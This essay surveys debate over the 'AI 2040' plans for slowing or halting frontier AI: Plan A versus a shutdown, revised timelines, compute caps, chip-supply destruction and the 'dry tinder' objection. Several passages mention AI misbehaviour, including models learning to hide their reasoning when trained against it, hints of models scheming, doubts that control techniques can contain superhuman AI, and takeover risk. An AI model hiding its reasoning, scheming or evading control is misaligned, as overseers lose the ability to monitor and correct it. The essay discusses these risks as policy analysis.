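Greenblatt sorted plans mainly by how much time and support safety researchers would have, whereas *AI 2040* sorts them by what the US government does about China. Depending on the scheme, someone who works "on Plan C" might be helping a company use its own lead or drafting federal rules. Plan D in *AI 2040* could include Greenblatt's D or E, since a racing company may or may not have a safety team that gets anything done. Plan S does not fit in a simple ranking by political will, because a government that lacked the will for Plan A would hardly have enough for a shutdown.

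Outcomes may fall between the lettered plans. Greenblatt has said that Plan A would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it or carried it out badly, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot and a poor version could lead to a better one. If he is right, a government that rejects the full deal need not go straight to Plan B or C.

Most people will hear only a sentence or two about such a document. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz listed the five points he expected people to discuss most, including a deal with China and monitoring of computing power, and none was a fallback plan. This is mild evidence against the fear that a tiered plan will draw attention to its weakest options.

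Axios also reported that the researchers said people can only delay superintelligence, not prevent it. That claim could discourage supporters of a halt more than any description of Plan C. The plan itself does not depend on the claim, since a shutdown is among the president's options and Plan A's pause has no fixed end.

### The forecast that overtook the timetable

The story's authors expected more time when they wrote it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so a deal in 2029 comes just early enough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a good deal. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo,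 who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) recounts, METR combined many test results into one score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, roughly 1.9 times the old rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues use the figure that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

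METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on its assumptions about how hard the tests were. If the true figure is 1.1 and the 80% figure is right, AI has sped up progress by only about 8%. The study's redactions also cover METR's evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them extend a recent trend at the same company. But the simplest methods ignore any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates could be too late as easily as too early.

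If the forecast is right, AI research will be largely automated about two years before the deal in *AI 2040*. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the story, countries pause at this level in the mid-2030s, after years of inspections and gradual increases in the cap. A deal signed in 2029 might have to begin with the pause, when countries would have much less experience with inspections.

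It would also be harder to reverse. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model's weights. Destroying data centres would not erase knowledge of a stolen method.

*AI 2040* uses 2029 because a story needs dates. Its authors never treated that year as the best one, and said in July that they wanted something like Plan A soon. Kokotajlo already thought that events would probably move a bit faster than in the story. A more serious problem is that none of the story's political sequence can happen by the end of 2027. In that sequence, growing disruption makes AI the main issue of an election, and the winner negotiates with China.

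In August, before they changed their forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had begun to reconsider the order. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an agreement afterwards. They argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

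In November the group called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Eight days later, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a more detailed way to slow down in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they used their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for that purpose, so a 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

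They think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place. The delay would move an explosion from September 2027 to September 2028, two months before the presidential election and four months before the winner took office. The Trump administration would therefore have to make the deal, and it was still rejecting international controls in November 2026.

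A shorter forecast makes preparing for Greenblatt's Plans C and D more valuable, because there is less time to build the political will for anything better. It also makes a pause more urgent. At least in this group, people who had written plans for a race asked for stronger action when the end of the race seemed closer.

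## How halt advocates received the tiered plans

Nate Soares of MIRI wants an international halt, but he called *AI 2040* the "best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen spelled out", according to Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the plan. Soares doubted that Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, would work as written. He hoped that attempting it would produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, the full shutdown, which he thought had a chance of succeeding.

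Soares doubted the safety research that would fill the extra time. He expected people who used AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer would probably be to back away from superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, and that people were more likely to push ahead than to accept this. Mowshowitz considered this a strong objection. But Soares did not think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal, because he could imagine an unusually competent and lucky humanity noticing the warning signs and stopping.

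MIRI researchers also argue that good test results from weak systems prove little about strong ones. The two views are compatible because a test can expose a failure even if no test can establish safety. Soares's hope depends on leaders treating such failures as a reason to stop. Plan A would make stopping easier than in a race, since inspectors would already be at work and a government that stopped would not hand its rival the lead.

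Soares is only one halt advocate. Much of the detailed criticism came from readers of the forum LessWrong, so it is a poor guide to what ControlAI, PauseAI or Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the plan.

### Why Lifland prefers a slowdown to a shutdown

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, wrote on X and LessWrong that he considers Plan S a big improvement on Plans B, C and D. He prefers a version that stops AI capabilities from advancing for at least three to five years, then allows slower progress than Plan A would. Plan A also starts with a pause, lasting about a year, so he and shutdown supporters disagree mainly about what should happen after the pause.

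His main reason is the risk that a deal would decline, which he puts at roughly 35 to 40% within five years, with wide error bars. Collapse and serious impairment each account for about half of that risk.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the project's own analysis puts the chance of decline within ten years at about 48%. Lifland's figure works out at 8 to 10% a year, which would make the ten-year chance 58 to 64%. Together, the two estimates imply that an agreement becomes more stable with age. One that survived its first five years would have a 13 to 20% chance of declining in the next five. Even if the risk stayed at that lower level, a newly signed agreement would have only a 21 to 29% chance of lasting 30 years, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a halt of several decades.

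These are judgements, since no comparable treaty exists. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, says such agreements often broke down in the group's war games. But a war game partly reflects its designers' assumptions, and its players face no real consequences for breaking a deal.

Lifland's next premise is that more capable AI makes each year of the agreement more useful. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would have done a good deal of alignment research using improved AI systems. If Plan S collapsed after three years, the world would still be better off than in an immediate race, but researchers would have got much less done. He also guesses that better AI would help the agreement last by producing technologies that stabilise it, but he is less sure of this because rapid progress could also be destabilising.

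He concedes that the opening phase of a shutdown is simpler and therefore harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators are more likely to cause a catastrophe by misjudging a model and letting development move too fast. If the deal were very unlikely to deteriorate, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain threats. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* similarly recommends Plan S to people who think the deal is stable and that scaling early helps little or is too dangerous.

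A simple inequality shows how these judgements fit together. Let p be the chance that the agreement declines. Let R_S and R_A be the risk of catastrophe in the race that follows, after Plan S and Plan A respectively, and let m be the extra risk that regulators under Plan A approve something fatal. If both plans are equally likely to decline and equally safe if they last, Plan A is better when

p(R_S − R_A) > m.

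Suppose p is 0.375, in the middle of Lifland's range. If the work done during Plan A lowers the risk of a later race by ten percentage points, Plan A is better as long as m is below 3.75 points, or below 0.75 points if the reduction is only two. If Plan A makes the later race more dangerous, Plan S is better even if regulators never make a mistake.

### Replies from supporters of a shutdown

One reader who replied to Lifland thought Plan S would be much easier to run than Plan A. It needs a single rule, that nobody trains a new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep judging safety cases, in which developers set out their evidence that a model will not do serious harm. The reader said nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones, and that Plan A makes sense only if government turns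 out to be surprisingly good. The reader cited human cloning and, more tentatively, nuclear power as technologies the world has held back. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which uses of computing power to permit.

A comment on the launch post by the AI Futures Project imagined how such judgements might go wrong. In its scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics feel that the company's model has become smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about a data centre harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, rivals have probably copied the method. Months later, researchers find hints that the models are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to deal with the problem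 between a war and an environmental conference.

The reader who wrote this guessed that such a system could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress. In the invented story, nobody openly breaks the treaty, so a threat to destroy a cheat's data centres would do little.

Another critic doubted that even the best control techniques could safely contain AI that outperforms top human experts, or that dozens of companies would all apply those techniques properly for years. The critic said Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained against their models' written reasoning, and feared a more dangerous version of the same thing. Such training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

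Critics care how many companies have such systems because small risks add up. If 30 companies each had a 0.1% chance a year of a fatal lapse, and the lapses were independent, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 14%. The real figure could be far lower, because one company's lapse need not defeat everyone else's defences.

Defenders of Plan A can answer that countries should pause earlier if control fails at the level of top experts. One participant in the launch discussion likewise said that the pause should come at whatever level is low enough for control to work. The lower that level is, the more Plan A resembles Plan S, and if today's models are already close to it, the two plans hardly differ.

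The critic of control techniques also thought that raising AI's capabilities might weaken the agreement by giving up an obvious place to stop. Both sides can easily recognise a ban on new models, but if a cap keeps rising, each government is tempted to argue for a little more. Lifland guessed the opposite, that better AI would make the agreement stronger. Neither view can be checked against a real agreement, because none exists.

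Some halt supporters objected to Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research. One feared that somebody would discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres could not prevent. This supporter wanted American and Chinese officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories, and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Someone replied that both governments would then know any dangerous method and could use it in secret. The supporter agreed that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay.

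Romeo Dean, another co-author, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation rather than from openness alone.

Another reader asked why the Plan S scenario left out human intelligence enhancement, which MIRI's leaders see as the main use for a long halt. One author replied that the alternative scenarios were less detailed, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The author thought raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly. The reader compared building superintelligence before then to making an irreversible life decision while drunk or tired.

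### Destroying the chip supply chain

The reader who wrote the story about the Indian company proposed a more drastic shutdown. Under the agreement, the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They would also break up the teams that know how to build this equipment. If the agreement failed, the reader expected that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, giving countries time to revive it.

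Some evidence supports a delay of this length. Another reader pointed out that China has been trying since roughly 2019 to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind. Reuters reported that engineers had completed a prototype in 2025 and were aiming for working chips by 2028. On that schedule, one part of the supply chain would take about nine years, even with government support and help from former employees of ASML, the only company that makes such machines. Countries that had dismantled the industry would lack working factories to learn from, but would know that the task was possible and roughly how to do it.

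One author thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. Under Plan A, a hidden project with about 500,000 high-end chips would compete with roughly 100 million that companies openly use for AI research. If countries had destroyed most of their chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 could give its owner a real advantage. The author imagined that by 2040, talks about restarting AI safely have stalled, while a secret project has made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

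The reader was less afraid of a secret project. Governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not want one, and the reader thought there was an over 70% chance that spies would uncover it. Chips tend to fail after about five years of use, so a project that began in 2030 would have lost most of its original hardware by 2040 unless it had kept spares. A secretly built superintelligence would also have few robots or drones to take over, whereas under Plan A the economy would be full of them.

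Scher and colleagues partly support the reader's confidence, since they think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. But a government could spread 100,000 chips over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find.

Fear of AI may not be enough to prevent cheating either. Another participant pointed out that each government can gain power by building AI slightly stronger than is best for everyone. Two very frightened governments will agree on a lower cap, but each still has a reason to exceed it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

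The reader also guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as the one that would follow a decision to dismantle the AI industry. Even the milder plan would therefore face fierce opposition from business.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, suggested a less destructive approach. He worked on *AI 2040* for months and considers it a tremendous contribution, but not the best plan he has seen. He would either attempt a long shutdown or follow what he calls Plan A*, which keeps much of Plan A but tightly limits the supply of computing power instead of building huge numbers of data centres. Algorithms would still be able to improve, but much more slowly, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. He thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another participant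 ranked Plan A* among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A and commented on a draft of it, raises a further objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*: computing power keeps growing under the plan while the deal holds back software progress. He compares this computing power to wooden structures that a city builds throughout its streets to study a fire it has stopped at its gates.

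By his reading of the project's figures, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, then

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C).

A hundredfold increase therefore gives a speed-up of 25, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 625, which Davidson rounds to 600.

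A comment on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that computing power cannot shorten everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips will not shorten the wait. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that such waiting takes up a tenth of a year-long explosion.

| Year the deal breaks | Computing power relative to 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion on Davidson's figures | Length if a tenth of the year cannot be shortened |
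|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About 37 days |

The waiting greatly changes the most extreme figure, but an explosion in 37 days would still leave governments very little time to respond. The danger is greater because companies would publish new software methods even if regulators forbade their use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

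Davidson notes that the objection matters less to people who are very pessimistic. If a race is already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk without Plan A is 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

A shutdown can have the same flaw. One LessWrong reader noticed that Plan S in *AI 2040* would let chip factories expand and chip research continue, and thought this might make the shutdown harmful overall if it eventually failed. The reader wanted fewer chips and a ban on research into better ones. The MIRI draft already restricts such research, so it is less exposed to this problem.

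The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. The proposal favours AI progress through more computing power over progress through better algorithms, because governments can destroy data centres but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from destroying America's data centres if America cheated, because America would destroy China's in return. He expects the losses to include chip factories and robots, and therefore most of the physical economy.

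Enforcement would also weaken China relative to the United States. In the 2040 scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. Both also keep some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, and China has only 8% of those, while the United States has 80%. If China enforced the deal, its computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

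Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI systems lethal powers at a time when Plan A assumes people cannot yet fully trust them.

Davidson's preferred alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Countries could switch to building data centres later if that looked safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they already had. This approach has serious drawbacks, because secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and developers with less computing power may have to use smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read. He is not sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software.

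### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan

Supporters of a slowdown and supporters of a halt had a similar argument earlier, over MIRI's draft agreement. One advocate of Plan A thought Scher and colleagues had blurred the claim that a halt must last for decades with the claim that it might have to. This advocate accepted only the weaker claim, and objected that banning AI research would slow alignment research too. Alignment research needs computing power, money and capable AI systems to study, as well as time. Larsen said it was reasonable to describe the draft as lacking a good exit plan.

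A supporter of the draft replied that Plan A had no better one. The draft creates an international body that can change the rules, and this body could judge safety cases once developers had produced credible ones. The supporter thought it made more sense to leave the details to people who would know more by then. Larsen answered that once the body began approving new models, the world would basically be back in Plan A.

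If Larsen is right, a halt and a slowdown differ mainly in what happens when regulators can't agree. Under the draft, the ban stays in force. If the draft's council decided on a restart by consensus, as it decides other matters, either the United States or China could block one indefinitely. That would protect against a reckless restart but could also tempt a frustrated government to leave. Plan A puts more pressure on regulators to let development continue, so it depends more on their willingness to refuse.

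Another supporter of the MIRI draft thought safety researchers could still get what they needed during a halt. A government team that needed more computing power could apply to the international body, which would ask independent experts whether the request was justified. Such permission would be routine under Plan A but an exception under the draft.

This supporter also considered the dispute premature, because any agreement would take at least a year to reach, and probably about three even if campaigns went very well. By then AI would already be at the limit of what was safe, so both sides would want to start with a halt. The AI Futures Project's November forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 strengthens this argument.

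The two sides also disagreed about political feasibility. Larsen thought a shutdown was probably a little harder to achieve than Plan A. He wasn't certain, because a shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general and would hate Plan A's automation of much of the economy. The supporter who had answered Larsen on exit plans expected countries to approach either goal in stages, as Scher and colleagues had proposed for their own agreement, and saw a shutdown as Plan A plus two or three more steps. On this view, someone who believes that skilled campaigners could win Plan A has little reason to stop there.

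### Reactions to the ranking itself

This last argument comes closest to a complaint about how tiered plans affect campaigns, but it challenges the choice of a slowdown instead of a halt as the top-ranked plan. Soares, Davidson and the readers who argued for a shutdown all criticised what Plan A would do if governments adopted it. In the exchanges described here, they did not object to *AI 2040* including Plans B, C and D.

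That is mild evidence that people who know the arguments well do not find the fallbacks very threatening. Campaigners who brief legislators might worry more, since they meet people who know only that the plans exist. But a commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the document was too strange to persuade anyone in politics. If so, its fallback scenarios probably won't reassure many politicians either.

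Supporters of a halt have a stronger complaint about how much attention each plan received. Plan A got a detailed story running to 2040, while Plan S got a short scenario with an ambiguous ending. However, one author told a reader who wanted stricter measures that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander presented Plan A as a minimum standard for judging other proposals, so halt advocates could still publish a fuller account of a shutdown and argue that it is better.

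People known for fallback plans also welcomed the document. Shlegeris called it the best summary of the range of plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but he decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. He called Plan A a good plan and hoped to see much more work on it, although his own plan had assumed that nobody would stop racing.
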